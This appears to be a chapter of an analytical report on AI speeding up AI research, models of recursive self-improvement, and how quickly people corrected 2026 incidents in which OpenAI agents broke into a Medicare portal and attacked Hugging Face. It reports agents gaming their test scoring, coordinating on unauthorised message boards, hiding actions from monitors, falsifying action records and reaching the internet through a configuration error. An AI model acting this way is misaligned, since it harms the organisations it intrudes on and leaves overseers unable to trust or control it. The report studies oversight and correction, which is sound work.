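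Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also reports that AlphaEvolve made one component of the training software for Gemini, Google's main model, 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so Gemini models helped speed up the training of their own successors. The developers described the gains as moderate and said the feedback loop took months.

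AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and engineers checked the change before adopting it. Chips are the slowest part of an AI system to change, because a new design usually takes two years or more to reach data centres in quantity.

People did a lot of the work around AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months finding out which goals and constraints would steer it towards valid solutions. The method has spread quickly, though. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

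AI systems have since improved quickly at narrow tasks of this type. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so training a real model would not become 52 times as fast.

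### How much AI research AI does

Most figures on this question come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share of code also doesn't measure how much of the research Claude does, because deciding what to write may take more skill than writing it.

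In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, also self-reported. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none of the work reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal messages and documents, so the figure could shift if staff wrote about their work differently.

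OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had, "according to our measurements", reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

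People still seem to help most in choosing what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. So models can catch some human mistakes, but their suggestions seldom improved on good choices, which is a reason not to hand them the decision.

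In an outside test of the same question, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, the finding fits the companies' own data, in which agents carry out well-specified work and people supply the direction.

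It is harder to say how much this speeds up research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much, but Anthropic expects the true figure was lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It also thought the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

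METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main figures from the results, which were published in November 2026. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own index of benchmarks, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and found that staff used the models mainly as assistants. It also warned that the index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

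METR's work is the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up improvement, but readers have to take much of it on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster.

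### Redesign that runs through a company

In all these cases of retraining and succession, a company that includes a model is redesigning itself. The company needs staff, data centres, chips and money, and a court can summon its directors. Regulators can therefore use the same tools against it as against any other firm, in principle before a new model exists. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems, and it paused some training in 2026.

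The company can also watch the work as it happens. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitoring program screens every action before it takes effect, and *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, in The Business Times, reports that it blocked about one in 47,000. A second program reviews records afterwards and, as Mint reports, passes about 50 cases a week to people. The agents make more than 200 million decisions a week, so people see only what the software selects. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

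So premise 4 is only partly true of current systems. They can rewrite their scaffolds with little help, but they depend on an institution to change their weights, and law and public pressure can influence that institution. That dependence could weaken in two ways. First, some redesign already happens outside the large companies, because Zhang and colleagues released their code and anyone with suitable hardware can retrain a model whose weights are public. Second, human review is becoming the slow step inside those companies, and a company under competitive pressure has a reason to reduce it. Anthropic reports that people cannot keep up with all the code Claude produces, and it now has Claude check proposed changes too. Anthropic ran this check on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website.

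### Firms that contain AI

Robert Miles left AI out of his description of companies, while the LessWrong post on organisational intelligence explosions counted a firm's computers as part of the firm. The post's view is harder to dismiss now that computers write most of a company's code than it was when they mostly stored records and did arithmetic.

Suppose an insurer has 500 people who assess claims. To change how they judge evidence, it must write guidance, train everyone and wait for habits to shift, and some people will carry on as before. If a model assesses the claims instead, the insurer can switch to a different model overnight and have every claim judged differently the next morning. Premise 2 is about members' brains, so it remains true of the insurer's remaining staff. But it no longer covers all of the insurer's thinking, and the reply works only if it does.

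Most firms rent their AI models and can choose among them but not redesign them. The supplier can redesign them, and one update may change, on the same day, how thousands of firms make decisions. Inertia gives ordinary institutions some protection against such simultaneous changes, because no two companies reorganise in quite the same way at the same time.

AI developers are the clearest case of institutions that can redesign part of themselves. Anthropic trains Claude, uses it for a growing share of its research, and then replaces it with the next Claude. Yudkowsky claims that a corporation cannot improve the algorithms it runs on. This is false for the share of research that Claude does, though it still holds for the directors and researchers who choose the goals. Such a company is both an institution and a partly self-redesigning AI system. Nearly all of the reassuring record of corporations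 comes from firms that could not redesign themselves in this way, so it is weaker evidence about AI developers than about car makers or banks, even if AI never acts outside a company's control.

Courts and regulators that use AI could improve part of their own analysis by replacing the model. An agency that uses a model to read company filings, for example, could replace it without new staff or a new law. It would still need a budget, a contract and someone willing to rely on the new model's output, and most public bodies take longer to arrange these than developers take to release the next model.

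## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

When an AI developer uses its current model to help build the next one, each gain in ability can help produce another. This *recursive improvement* could get faster with every generation and leave regulators less and less time to react. It could also slow down, because each gain takes more work than the last. The outcome depends on whether models get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

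### From Good to Yudkowsky

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that his argument also covers research by a mixture of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, even if no program edits its own code, provided that each round's improvements make the next round more productive.

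In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much extra thinking a mind gets back if it spends some of its thinking on improving how it thinks. He expected large returns, partly because brains kept improving during human evolution without any sign that later improvements needed far more natural selection than earlier ones. But he presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

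Good's conclusion doesn't follow from the feedback loop alone, because such loops can run at very different rates, as Grace noted. A savings account that pays 1 percent interest is also a feedback loop, but its balance takes about 70 years to double. Anyone who expects disaster from a feedback loop therefore needs evidence that the loop is fast.

### A model with one parameter

A simple model shows what kind of evidence would settle the matter. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let C be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far. With suitable units,

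A = C^r.

The *returns parameter* r is the number of times software quality (A) doubles when cumulative research (C) doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, developers need four times as much cumulative research to make it twice as good.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research each month, so

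dC/dt ∝ A = C^r.

To double A, developers have to multiply C by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But AI now does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
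|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7.2 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. They take less than two years at r = 2 and decades at r = 0.7.

 

Research gets harder in all four rows. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much research as the last, but progress still speeds up because AI does research twice as fast after each doubling. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also argues that improvements can take more and more work while arriving sooner and sooner. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't show that self-improvement will fade.

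If r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, about 20.5 months at r = 2 and 55 months at r = 1.2. Real software can't improve infinitely, so the model must fail before then. It treats research as pure thinking, which leaves out the chips that experiments need, the time experiments take, the months needed to train a leading AI model and the physical limits on software efficiency. Training a large new AI model, for example, would take much longer than the eight-day doubling at the end of the first row. The model also leaves out the extra chips that a successful developer can buy.

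*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) analyzes how the time needed to build a successor limits acceleration. Its central quantity, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, compares the strength of the self-improvement feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. If this number is above 1, a small extra gain in one generation leads to a larger extra gain in the next. But the extra gain can grow only by that factor per development cycle, however much research a company does in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it grows by at most 50% every six months. To go faster, a company would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

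### Estimates of r

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and reward). Their estimates fall on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it. They also warn that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

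When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut. It measures software by *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given capability. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles every 7.6 months, so the six months in the example above is plausible. Research staff and the chips available for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1, which is the threshold.

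The result is this neat mostly because the figures are rough. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of algorithmic progress, and the table shows the r that each would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
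| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

These values include both the 27-year case and the 20-month case, so the data don't justify confidence about whether r is above or below 1. Research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than threefold a year, and software is not improving correspondingly faster, r is lower than estimated in the table.

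### Can thinking replace computing power?

An AI that does research needs chips both to think and to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that only about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. Suppose AI gives a laboratory a thousand times as much thinking but no more experiments. If every project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, then by Amdahl's law research will not quite double in speed. If thinking can partly replace experiments, the gain is larger. Under a standard economic formula that gives the two inputs equal weight, research effort would rise about 32-fold, the square root of a thousand.

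In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how readily researchers and computing power can replace each other. By one method, they could do so readily. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of leading models, they found the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues call these results inconclusive and suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

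Computing power could also limit progress by determining which new algorithms are useful. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. If new algorithms help only at a larger scale, a developer with a fixed stock of chips will eventually be unable to benefit from them. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. If chips became scarce, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller models.

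### How strong the loop is now

The simple model assumes that research effort rises in step with software. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with something measurable. They multiply three quantities:

- the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, which corresponds to r;
- the rise in research effort from more capable AI;
- the rise in AI capability from better algorithms.

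If the product is above 1, the acceleration is *self-sustaining*, meaning progress keeps getting faster even with the same number of people and chips. Fully automating research does not guarantee this, because the product can still be below 1.

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

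The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported was real, it works out to 9 percent per point. With a fixed number of people and chips, each doubling of software would then take about a third longer than the last, much as in the r = 0.7 row. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

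But this result depends heavily on r. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise, and Tom Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been increasing. In a note on METR's website, Cunningham and his coauthor Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

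### Growth spurts and lossy self-improvement

AI may improve some parts of its own development much more than others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause *growth spurts*, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with whatever is holding it back. Progress could also accelerate only in tasks that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

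In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. He argues that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at something else. Lambert remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about automated machine learning, which never changed his job, though he expects language models to have more effect.

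Lambert also doubts that adding agents will help for long. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four, but few people could think of useful tasks for 300 every day, and agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions. This is a good description of a laboratory where people assign the work. Lambert thinks the models will soon face the same problem when they assign it themselves, but he gives little evidence for this part of his argument, which matters most for recursive improvement.

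The last source of friction he lists is that people decide which projects get computing power. He thinks this slows progress very little. It matters more for correction, because it would be hard for an AI system to use billions of dollars' worth of chips without anyone in the company approving it.

Revenue could have the opposite effect, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in a simple simulation based on recent trends. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent automation in other sectors, growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. As with r above 1, this really means that something outside the model would have to stop the growth. Politics might stop it, since local opposition led to the cancellation of at least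 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### A large jump that fades

Even if r is below 1, full automation could make progress very fast for a time. The parameter r determines how the pace changes from one doubling to the next, but the starting pace depends on how much research is being done. If a company replaced its human researchers with AI systems that did ten times as much research, the next doubling would take a tenth of the time.

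In the example with r = 0.7, the first doubling would then take 18 days instead of six months. Each later doubling would still take 1.35 times as long as the last, but the first five would take about six months in total instead of five years, and all ten would take 32 months instead of 27 years. Progress would slow throughout, but people outside the company would still experience it as an explosion.

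Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden treat the two effects separately in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They assume that full automation would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, and that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6. A jump this large requires automation to arrive fairly suddenly. If AI takes over research gradually, the same gain is spread over years, and some of it has already happened.

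### Has progress sped up?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data, described earlier, is consistent with this. If AI accounted for 80 percent of the rise to 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include a doubling.

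Burtsev shows that a company can speed up just by adding people and chips while its reproduction number stays below 1, so a faster pace alone is not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Conversely, just after the number passes 1, the extra growth is so slight that it looks like ordinary progress. To tell whether acceleration is self-sustaining, an outsider would need to know how much each new model adds to research productivity and how much harder the next improvement has become, but companies publish little of this.

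Looking at one company at a time can also mislead, because improvements spread through publications, products and staff who change jobs. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so the industry accelerates even though neither company would alone.

Forecasts made before most of this evidence varied a good deal. In an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective computing power, which combines chips with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could build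 its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

### Doubling times and correction delays

In the simple model of delayed correction, a regulator fails if its response takes longer than 1.44 doubling times of the harm. If we pessimistically assume that the harm doubles whenever the software does, a software doubling time of six months gives the regulator 8.7 months to respond. This limit changes in proportion to the time later doublings take.

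| r | A correction process of three months | A correction process of four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Too slow after about 15 months | Too slow from the start |
| 1.2 | Too slow after about 38 months | Too slow from the start |
| 1 | Always fast enough | Always too slow |
| 0.7 | Always fast enough | Too slow for the first 7 years |
| 0.7, after a tenfold jump | Too slow for the first 6 months | Too slow for the first 9 years |

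A three-month process can keep up indefinitely if r is 1 or less and there is no sudden jump. If r is above 1, self-improvement eventually becomes too fast for the process, unless chips, training time or physical limits slow the doublings first. Even at the start, a three-month process would narrowly miss the stricter standard that Åström applied to balancing sticks, which requires the delay to be less than about half a doubling time.

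For a process that takes years, r matters much less. A four-year rulemaking is too slow for anything that doubles every six months, even if the doubling time never shrinks. It would also be too slow at the 7.6-month doubling time estimated for the years when people did nearly all the research. This comparison is weakest in assuming that harm grows as fast as software improves. The computing time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold by 2026, but nobody has shown that the harm done by AI rose by the same factor.

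## Correction times in the AI incidents of 2026

Doubling times set a theoretical limit on how late a correction can come. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers, and the dates of the events that followed show how long people took to notice and respond.

Two well-documented cases involve OpenAI. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. In July, agents that the company was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

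### Two corrections, day by day

The table counts days from 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face reached its height according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and from 18 June, when the other agent entered the Medicare portal. (It was already 19 June in Australia.)

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | 11 July | 18 June |
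| Someone detects it | Hugging Face, during the attack | OpenAI, by 12 August (day 55) |
| Someone stops it or closes the way in | 13 July (day 2) | 15 September (day 89) |
| OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 55) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July (day 10) | 10 September (day 84) |
| The public learns who was responsible | 21 July (day 10) | 24 September (day 98) |
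| OpenAI announces a training pause | 18 August (day 38) | No separate pause |
| Outside evaluators report | 26 August (day 46) | No public report |
| Legislators act | 9 September, a senator's letter (day 60) | 6 October, a hearing (day 110) |
| Regulators or ministers act | 14 October, subpoenas (day 95) | 10 November, a reform plan (day 145) |

Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. It did so two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. An internal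 alert followed on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

Counting from 11 July understates how long detection took. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, so detection took about two months. It also reports that OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

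Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI recorded the incident 55 days after the break-in, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The portal went offline 89 days after the break-in.

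The agency took the remaining five days. OpenAI's e-mail arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, at an address for public tips, and nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the flaw after the weekend and took the portal offline on Tuesday evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident four days later.

OpenAI seems to have become quicker since. Kwon told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company now monitored models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this monitoring had let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours, compared with 84 days for Medicare. This is only one case and relies on the company's own account, but it suggests that most of the earlier delay came from poor monitoring and a reluctance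 to report, since the people at OpenAI thought no faster in October than in June.

### Who did the correcting

The victims and the developer stopped the incidents themselves. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems, and OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its most advanced training (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. That pause ended on 1 October and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

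The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems the day before. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI corrected itself quickly, but outsiders have had to take part of the correction on trust.

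Outside evaluators were slower but explained the attack better. On 21 July OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test they were taking. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. Hiding the solutions better would therefore have left most of the motive in place. The evaluators examined only the period from 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI first knew its agents were misbehaving. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, says the company knew and let the tests continue.

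Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate demand from a Democratic senator, Chris Van Hollen, and Bernie Sanders's plan for a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules. It also reports that Congress did little after a bipartisan group in 2024 recommended spending $32 billion on AI and its safeguards. Australia's legislators were faster. They questioned Kwon in public 26 days after OpenAI's e-mail and got an apology and promises of earlier warnings.

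In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, which only collect evidence. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer, so the 95 days in the table overstate how long the FTC took to start. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in the same week as the subpoenas. If their case took the median time for a federal civil trial, 33.7 months, it would reach a courtroom in the summer of 2029.

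On 10 November, Australia's ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and announced a new AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

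### Small harms from systems people could switch off

People corrected these systems, but the conditions were favourable. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. Neither case is evidence about how long people would need to stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere or was working to avoid shutdown.

The harm was also limited. OpenAI found no sign that the agent in the Medicare portal had seen patients' records, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor. OpenAI reported that the July agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on services other than Hugging Face. An equally quick break-in at a hospital could have done lasting damage before anyone noticed. The 89 days in the Medicare case would have mattered much more if the harm had been serious.

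The Hugging Face attack did spread faster than Hugging Face responded. Within hours of one agent finding a way in, hundreds of others were using it. Growing from one agent to a hundred takes nearly seven doublings, so the number of attackers must have doubled at least every few hours. In the simple model of delayed correction, a measured response would also have had to arrive within a few hours, but Hugging Face took two days. Its response still succeeded because it halted the attack outright, and because the attackers came from a limited pool of about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, some 700 of which joined in.

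As with withdrawn medicines, the typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest, because they include only incidents that somebody discovered. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its e-mail. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so some of those organisations may have waited much longer than Services Australia did.

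### Five years of European law

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to set binding rules for AI, and AI changed a lot while legislators were writing the Act. The right-hand column of the table uses METR's estimates of the longest tasks leading models could complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Date | Step in the law | AI at the time |
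|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | Tasks of a few seconds (GPT-3) |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for general-purpose models | A few minutes (GPT-4) |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 10 to 20 minutes (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 to 4 hours (GPT-5) |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | Agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before |

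The original proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing, and set no separate duties for models that can do many things. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. Parliament then added such duties, and they stayed in the final agreement of December 2023 even though France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for these models.

The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, require its withdrawal from the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. These powers came 63 months after the proposal. In the simple model, a process that slow can keep up with a harm only if the harm takes at least 44 months to double. But this delay happens only once, and the Commission should be able to use its powers much faster than legislators created them.

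They would still have been of limited use in July, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI says the more capable of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that it never planned to release. European legislators had mostly expected harm to come from products, much as Narayanan and Kapoor did when they argued that slow adoption would limit AI's effects.

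Australia is trying to move faster, with legislation planned for 2027, but much of that legislation is still undecided. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider" making reports mandatory and time-bound. The government has published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the recommendations fit the problem.

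### Ways to correct faster

A duty to report incidents within 48 hours would have saved 27 of the 84 days before Australia heard about the Medicare break-in. Detection took most of the other 57 days. A reporting deadline can't shorten detection, and may even make a company less keen to look for incidents. The Australian plan tries to counter this by offering some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly. OpenAI says it would support mandatory reporting.

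The recipient also has to be ready. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. HeadTopics, which reports the remark, gives no source for his figures. If they are roughly right, OpenAI's e-mail lay unread for more than three times as long as an attacker would have needed to exploit a newly detected flaw.

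*Thresholds agreed in advance* shorten the decision step, because a developer or a government has already named a capability or an event and said what will follow. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can change that number without a new law. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt national rules that depend on capability, with testing standards and independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

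The problem with capability thresholds is that someone has to measure the capability, and the Hugging Face attack happened during such a measurement. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to find out how much its models could do. A threshold based on events would have been more useful here. OpenAI has since added an alarm that goes off when a model in testing uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The alarm is similar to the automatic halts on stock exchanges, and both depend on someone having chosen the right thing to watch.

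*Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems, could shorten the time needed for detection and attribution. METR and Redwood came to OpenAI after the July attack and had six days. Evaluators who were already there in May might have asked about the message boards then. But an evaluator who finds a problem still needs someone with the power to stop the system. At present that is the company, which also decides how much the evaluator may see and publish.

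*AI-assisted oversight* speeds up the reading of records. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help search about 50 petabytes of records for incidents like the one in Australia. Even if only a thousandth of those records were text, one person reading day and night at 240 words a minute would need more than 60,000 years. Hugging Face also used AI to detect the attack and reconstruct it afterwards. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no break-ins at Australian government sites.

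A search of this kind depends on accurate records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined after the July attack, agents had falsified some of the record of their actions, though METR considered this small in scale. Faster reading also leaves the other steps as slow as before, which limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). A model could have opened the e-mail to Services Australia within a second, but OpenAI had already held the information for 29 days, and no amount of computing power would have shortened that delay.

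### Ways to slow the systems down

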